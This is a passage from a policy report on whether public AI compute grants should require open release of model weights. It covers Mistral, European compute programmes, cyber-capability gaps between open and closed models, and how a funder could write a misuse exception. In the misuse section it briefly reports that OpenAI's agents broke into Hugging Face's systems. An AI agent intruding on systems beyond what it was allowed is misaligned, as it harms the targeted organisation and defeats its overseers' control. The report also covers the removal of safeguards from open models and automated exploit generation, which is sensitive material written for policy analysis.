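Its members served in a personal capacity, but several had an interest in the outcome. They included Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Yann LeCun of Meta, which was then publishing its Llama models. Another member, the former digital minister Cédric O, advised Mistral and owned shares in it.

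France has taken up parts of the report. The commission had proposed an international fund for public-interest AI with €500 million a year. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, France and its partners launched Current AI, a partnership with a similar purpose and an initial $400 million. Around the time of the summit, President Macron announced €109 billion of private AI investment in France, according to the record of a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. It is unclear how much the commission's report contributed to that. Neither initiative created a general duty to publish model weights.

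### Would companies still apply?

A company that grows out of university research often has little to offer investors except the exclusive right to its technology. If it has to publish its model, a larger rival can immediately sell the same product. Even a company that could survive this might prefer to rent private cloud computing. A strict release requirement could therefore leave public compute to the applicants with the least commercially valuable technology.

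The best available evidence is indirect. Króliński and Lemke (2026), in *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups*, interviewed five Polish start-ups, four organisations that support them, and the operator of an AI Factory in Kraków. Six of the ten raised concerns about the security of their intellectual property. One start-up said up to 95% of its value came from data it had collected and labelled. It had bought its own machines, mainly to save money but also to protect this data.

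A requirement to release only the weights would still hurt a company that has paid to collect valuable data. A model trained on that data captures much of its value, so a competitor could use the model without paying to collect the data.

But all five start-ups also named the cost of computing as an important constraint, which gives a funder some bargaining power. Króliński and Lemke do not report asking anyone whether they would accept free computing in return for publishing a model. Neither of Poland's two AI Factories was operating yet, so the start-ups were describing what they expected to need. None of them was building a large language model, and a developer of general-purpose models might feel differently about release. The study shows that companies care about both secrecy and cost, but not how many would leave if they had to choose.

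Firms do not currently have to release their models openly. Marek Kasztelnik, who coordinates the Kraków AI factory, said that its operator, the computing centre Cyfronet, takes no share of its users' intellectual property. He contrasted this with venture capital investors, who usually demand a stake in the company.

Germany has gone further in building companies with public money. *Next Frontier AI*, from the federal agency for breakthrough innovation (SPRIND), describes a two-year contest meant to produce three European frontier AI laboratories. Up to ten teams can receive €3 million each in the first stage, up to six can receive €8 million each in the second, and up to three can receive €15.5 million each in the last. A team funded in all three stages could get €26.5 million, and the whole contest could cost about €125 million.

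SPRIND's description of the contest includes no requirement to publish models and no terms on who will own them. SPRIND quotes the awards before VAT, which suggests that it is buying research rather than giving grants. When European public bodies buy research, the developer usually keeps the intellectual property and the buyer gets a right to use the results. SPRIND also wants the winners to attract private investment and compete internationally, which would be harder if they had to give everything away. Two of the first ten teams have not made their names public. The contracts may still contain release terms, but the contest looks designed for companies that keep what they build.

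### Mistral as a test case

Mistral has released some models openly and kept others to itself. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the company in Paris in 2023. It released its first model, Mistral 7B, that September under the Apache 2.0 licence. It thanked the operators of Leonardo, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Italy, for their resources and help. In December it released a stronger model, Mixtral, under the same licence.

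In February 2024 Mistral launched Mistral Large without publishing the weights. On the same day it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and offered the model through its cloud. This embarrassed some politicians who had defended Mistral as a European, open alternative to American companies.

Mistral has since varied its terms from model to model. It released the weights of Mistral Large 2 for research only in July 2024, and kept Mistral Medium 3 closed in May 2025. In December 2025 it returned to Apache 2.0 for Mistral Large 3, its biggest model at the time. The licence of Devstral 2, a programming model released the same month, excludes companies with revenue above $20 million a month. Mistral has not published the training data for any of its main models.

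Mistral has still attracted investors. In September 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led a €1.7 billion funding round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. The French public investment bank, Bpifrance, is also a shareholder. Króliński and Lemke report that Mistral has since borrowed $830 million towards its own data centres.

Mistral's success is good evidence against the claim that nobody will invest in a company that publishes its models. It is weaker evidence that a company could cope with a strict release requirement, because Mistral chose which models to publish and when, and withheld some of the most valuable ones. Mistral is also a single, unusually successful company, and nobody can count the spinouts that failed to raise money after publishing their work.

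A release requirement on Mistral's computing time on Leonardo would have made little difference to the company. It would have covered an early model that Mistral published anyway, but not Mistral Large, unless the contract extended to later models trained elsewhere. By the time a company's weights are worth a great deal, it may no longer need public computers.

Supporters of a European champion argue that Europe needs at least one company large enough to keep its best researchers and compete with American laboratories, and that governments should not weaken it by giving away its work. Tarkowski and Sieker agree that Mistral is Europe's only leading frontier laboratory, but conclude that public computing centres should serve many smaller customers instead of relying on one. The case for a champion also depends on the company staying European, which a government cannot take for granted unless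 it has some power to block a sale.

### Is publishing enough?

Open weights are little use to people who cannot run them. Tan, Vincent and colleagues argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) that open models need public institutions to host, improve and oversee them, since few organisations can afford to do this themselves. Tan has an interest in this conclusion, as he helps run the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit service that made Apertus available to the public.

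Some evidence supports the claim about cost. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission notes that a model with over 10 million daily users consumes more energy within a few weeks of use than it did in training. One of the start-ups in the Interface study called running a model "the most expensive part of all this". Another thought that commercial clouds could handle this stage and that the larger gap was in training. Small models are much cheaper to run, so the problem is most serious for large models with many users.

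The claim that public hosting would solve the problem is less well supported. Tarkowski and Sieker want gigafactories to offer it, along with permanent storage for open models and data. They also want more public money for the software that AI developers share, and point to France's €32 million commitment to scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. These proposals are sensible, but a government could still pay to host a model that few people want. Baker suggests judging projects by how many people choose to use them, and measuring satisfaction separately where people have no choice.

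Firefox, which Baker worked on, was open and popular, but it lost most of its users after Google launched Chrome and promoted it through its own websites and Android phones. Baker concludes from this that European funders should pay for design, deployment and maintenance as well as development.

Baker also wants publicly funded assets to remain available to the public if their owner is sold or restructured, and cites the open-source database MySQL as an example. MySQL began in Scandinavia and ended up with the American company Oracle after two sales. Its founders used their right to copy and develop the code to start a separate version, MariaDB, and set up a foundation to look after it. A private equity firm later bought a struggling company built on MariaDB, but the foundation continued its work.

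Something similar has already happened with Poro, a publicly supported Finnish AI model. In 2024 the American chipmaker AMD bought Silo AI, one of Poro's developers, for about $665 million. Poro's weights were already public under Apache 2.0, so AMD could not take them back. But the buyer of such a company gets its staff, any unpublished data and the right to decide whether later versions will be open. Open release therefore protects what a developer has already published, but a funder that wants future versions to be open needs other terms, such as placing the project with an independent foundation. Baker recommends standard governance rules for this purpose but doesn't draft the clauses.

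### Between open and closed

Several designs would give the public something without requiring a company to publish everything at once.

| Design | What the public gets | What the developer keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | The weights after a fixed period | A head start | The model may be out of date |
| Open base model, closed products | A general model to adapt | Specialised versions and paid services | The developer may publish a poor base model |
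| Preference in scoring bids | More open projects among the winners | The freedom to apply with a closed model | Applicants may promise more than they deliver |
| Free open track, paid closed track | A published model or a fee | A choice between them | Young companies may be unable to pay |

Software companies already use delayed release. Under the Business Source License, which the company behind MariaDB introduced, code becomes open source after at most four years. That is far too long for a language model, because smaller models were beating BLOOM on English benchmarks within a year. Even a year's delay could remove most of the practical value, though researchers can still learn a lot from an old model. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI voluntarily published the weights of its best model from the year before.

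Mistral's business is fairly close to the second design, and some Cyfronet customers already use its machines to build products on open-weight models. A funder would have to specify which version the developer must publish, because a base model that cannot hold a conversation is useful to a skilled team but not to a small town council.

For the third design, Baker suggests using the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which ranks projects by how much they publish, and giving the more open ones extra money and computing time. EU state-aid rules similarly allow a company's research project to receive up to 15 percentage points more aid if it shares its results widely, including as open-source software. Such a preference would discourage fewer applicants than a strict requirement, but it would work only if the funder wrote the promised release into the contract and could reclaim the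 money if the developer failed to deliver it.

The last design is closest to the French system, which offers free supercomputer time for open research. EuroHPC already charges large companies, but small ones pay nothing even if they keep their models private. Making small companies choose between open release and paying would remove that benefit, and would most affect those with the least money. The design might also simplify the law. Kasztelnik explained that free access for selected companies can count as state aid that distorts competition, and Poland had not yet settled how to offer free time on its national share of the machines. A company paying the market price would not normally be receiving aid. Funders could also use companies' willingness to pay to measure how much keeping a model private is worth to its developers, which they have no measure of now.

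## How should the risk of misuse affect a release requirement?

Some developers withhold a model because it could help people do serious harm. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. Copies remain on other websites and private computers even if the developer takes down the original. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot see what they do with it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a company that runs a model on its own servers can detect misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. A strict release requirement would make developers give up these controls, whatever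 the model could do.

The usual reply is that a funder should consider how much danger a release adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that researchers should compare what people can do with an open model to what they can already do with closed models and web searches. If a criminal can download a better model from a Chinese company, withholding a weaker European one protects nobody and deprives hospitals and universities of it.

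This reply is convincing for most models, but it has to hold in each dangerous field separately, since a model that is mediocre overall could still be the best one available for designing viruses. And if every developer compares its model only with the last one published, a series of modest releases can add up to a large increase in danger for which no single developer is responsible. The reply also doesn't justify releasing a model that is more capable than any open model already available, so a European funder needs to know how close its models are to the most capable open ones.

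### How far behind are open models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, and the best closed model scored 368. A closed model had matched Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

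The real gap may be longer, because laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

Open models are further behind in hacking. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, the top open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160, about the level the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The closed leaders had since reached 171. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests. In July, UK AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months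 for open models released during most of 2025. It used different tests, so we can't tell from the two estimates whether the gap has changed since the summer.

A model can also be close to the best models in general ability but well behind them in hacking. In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart tested the cyberattack ability of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

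UK AISI values the gap because it gives defenders time to prepare. They can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download something similar. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities this way with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai. But the time is short. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's latest models have already beaten the hardest simulated network UK AISI has built to test hacking ability. If the gap stays at six or seven months, an open-weight model could do the same by the summer of 2027.

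These figures describe the best open models in the world, and no European public model is among them. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* puts even Mistral 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese systems. According to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, more than 40 times as many as the larger Apertus model and over 300 times as many as Prelude. Publishing Apertus or Prelude probably gave attackers nothing they wanted. A project that used public computing time to train a leading Chinese model further would be different, because it would start with one of the most capable open models.

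### What attackers have done so far

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It explained that attackers combined widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). These resellers sell access to models without permission, so keeping a model's weights private does not fully keep it from criminals. The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses.

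This confirms that criminals find open models useful, but it does not show how many of the attacks would have failed without them. It is also weak evidence about European public models, because an attacker has no obvious reason to choose them over stronger Chinese ones.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Claude Mythos had leaked in April. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, he largely stands by that view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but says he is nervous about it. He points out that finding a weakness is only one step in an attack. Still, that step has become cheap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received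 the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release.

Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In the same article, Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. This exchange has little bearing on a release requirement in Europe today, because attackers and defenders will both download the best model available, and for now that is not a publicly funded European one.

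### Can a developer make open weights safer?

No known method guarantees safety, but UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) identifies two as especially important. One is to remove harmful material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The other is a full-access audit, in which testers get the weights and measure what a determined attacker could do with them. In research focused on dangerous biology, UK AISI, the non-profit EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found that models trained on filtered data resisted later malicious training over ten times better than models with defences added after training. Filtering caused little loss of general ability.

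UK AISI warns that filtering web-scale text is expensive and can lower the quality of the data. Filtering may also work less well against hacking than against dangerous biology, because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill that most developers want to keep, while dangerous biology may depend more on specific facts that a developer can leave out.

UK AISI's findings are relevant to how funders write their terms, although it did not test a European public model. A developer has to filter the data before training, so a funder that wants this must ask for it when it awards the computing time. Filtering also slightly complicates full openness, because a team should publish its filtering method, as it would any other part of its work, but not a ready-made collection of everything the filter caught.

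### What have advisers recommended?

In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee saw a credible security risk in the uncontrolled spread of highly capable open models, but thought a ban would be disproportionate and probably ineffective. It did not want the government to favour either open or closed models. It asked the AI Safety Institute, as UK AISI was then called, to find ways of tracking released models and to review whether it was safe to publish the weights, code and data of certain types. The committee was writing before open models could do much hacking, so its account of the risk is more dated than its general position.

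UK AISI has taken no public position on release requirements. It says open-weight models have real benefits, including for its own safety research. The options it lists include withholding the weights of high-risk systems, releasing a model in stages and checking who its users are.

CFG comes closest to proposing a rule. It notes that developers now decide for themselves what is safe to publish, so one company can release the kind of model that another considers too dangerous. It proposes tiered release, in which more capable models would need stronger evidence of safety before publication and weak models would face few restrictions. AI safety institutes would set the thresholds, and CFG suggests in *can open weight models ever be safe* that they work with specialist bodies such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

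CFG would also give open projects preference when AI Factories allocate computing time. It rejects "blanket mandates" for open models in government purchasing, arguing that closed models are often better. For compute grants, it proposes only the preference. If that preference were combined with tiered release, an applicant could win computing time by promising to publish a model that then fails the safety test. CFG does not discuss this case. The contract would need a clause stating that the developer has not broken its promise.

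### Would a "CERN for AI" publish its models?

CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. LAION had the same openness in mind when it wrote its petition, but some later proposals for international AI laboratories resemble a weapons facility more than CERN. In the *Financial Times* in April 2023, the investor Ian Hogarth, who later became chair of UK AISI, described an "Island" where researchers would build the most powerful systems under the best security available, and which those systems could leave only once they were provably safe. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a similar, highly secure body, the Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI.

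The EU's version is mainly about sharing machines. In February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen compared the planned gigafactories to a CERN for AI, meaning that scientists and companies of all sizes could use them. That leaves open whether those users would publish anything. Bas and Acelas (2024), in *Compute for Good*, had suggested using the AI Factories as a pilot for a CERN for AI. They doubted that EuroHPC's machines would produce frontier models, because many users share them and the largest technology companies have far more computing power. They wanted the computing time to go to neglected applications, research on trustworthy AI, and tests of other developers' models.

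A funder can therefore infer little about release from the name. A laboratory that spreads existing technology more widely has good reason to publish its models. But if a laboratory builds a more powerful model than anyone else has, it cannot argue that release adds little risk, because nothing comparable would already be available to download.

### The AI Act's exemption and its limit

EU law already links openness to risk. The AI Act normally requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build on the model. Article 53 waives these duties if the developer publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use under a free and open-source licence. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, but does not have to publish the training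 data or code. A model can therefore qualify for the waiver without being fully open.

A model loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer can try to rebut this presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model whose training took fewer. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. The Act does not forbid these developers to publish the weights, but some of these duties are hard to fulfil once the public has copies.

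A common estimate of training compute is 6 × active parameters × training tokens, where tokens are the words and word fragments the model reads. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct it. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those count as active.

| Case | Calculation | Operations | Compared with 10²⁵ |
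|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model with 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 times |
| Mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion active parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 36% |
| UK grant of 1 million GPU-hours | 10⁶ × 3,600 seconds × (4 × 10¹⁴) | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 14% |

The last row assumes that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak rate of the chips in Isambard-AI. At that rate a company would need about seven of the UK's largest grants to reach the threshold, so a start-up training its own model from scratch on one grant would stay well below it. EUROPA's model could end up above or below the threshold. A dense model of the minimum size would pass it after training on about 4 trillion tokens.

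### Why compute is only a rough guide to danger

The first two models in the table could have the same total number of parameters even though one takes ten times as much computing to train, and we wouldn't expect that one to be ten times as dangerous. Developers also learn to get the same capabilities with less computing. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the performance of the best models from a year or less earlier.

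Specialised biology models are the clearest problem. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released openly in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion units of DNA and other genetic code. By the same formula, its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter of the EU threshold. Its developers nonetheless left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms because they feared misuse. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, set a reporting threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than for other models. The EU's rules on systemic risk cover only general-purpose models, so a narrow biology model may fall outside them however dangerous it is.

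Compute is also a poor guide to the ability of a model that builds on a stronger one. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and Franzen reports particularly large improvements in tasks that require repeated coding, tool use and debugging. A start-up could use a modest grant to further train any model it had downloaded, or to train a small model on a stronger model's answers. In either case, the grant would pay for only a fraction of the computing behind the result. A funder should therefore also ask which existing models a project builds on and which field it is in.

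### How could a funder write the exception?

Developers usually have a reason to play down the dangers of their models, but a company required to publish a valuable model has a reason to exaggerate them, because a finding of danger would let it keep the weights private. Someone other than the developer therefore has to test the model. In the UK the obvious choice is UK AISI, with biosecurity specialists where necessary. The EU has no equivalent body, but CFG suggests that the growing group of evaluators around the Commission's AI Office could test open-weight releases. They would need their own computing time, and in 2024 Bas and Acelas proposed reserving some for the AI Office.

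Most projects should not need a full test. The funder could ask for one if a model specialises in biology or chemistry, builds on one of the strongest existing models, or is likely to come near the AI Act threshold. A nine-billion-parameter language model like Prelude would be published without one.

The testers would have full access to the weights and would judge the model by what it could do in the hands of a skilled attacker, who might remove its safeguards. They would compare it with the best model already available to download, separately for hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. If it offered no substantial advantage in any of these areas, the developer would have to publish it. Each new model could be only slightly more dangerous than the last, so the contract should also set a fixed limit for the most serious harms, such as real help in making a pandemic virus. That limit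 would apply even if a similar model were already public.

The funder should agree the tests and any data filtering before training starts, and set a deadline for the result, perhaps eight weeks after the developer hands over the finished weights. Models date quickly, so a longer delay would make the release less useful. Chinese companies have shown that a short wait is practical. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own servers on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) and published the weights twelve days later. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 to complete safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Fasano and colleagues still found the model's safeguards weak after release, which is a reason to make publication depend on the test result and not merely on a delay.

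If the testers block the release, the developer should still publish a description of the model, a list of its data sources, whatever code is safe to share, and a summary of the testers' findings without dangerous details. Vetted researchers could apply to use the model under supervision, much as they do for medical records. The testers should review the decision every six months, because a model adds less danger as others catch up. If open models stay as far behind closed ones in hacking as they are now, even a model that matches the best closed ones might be publishable within a year, unless it had crossed the fixed limit. Until its release, the developer would have a product built partly at public expense that its competitors could not copy. The contract could require the developer to pay the market price for its computing time if it sells access to the model, so that it gains less from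 a finding of danger.
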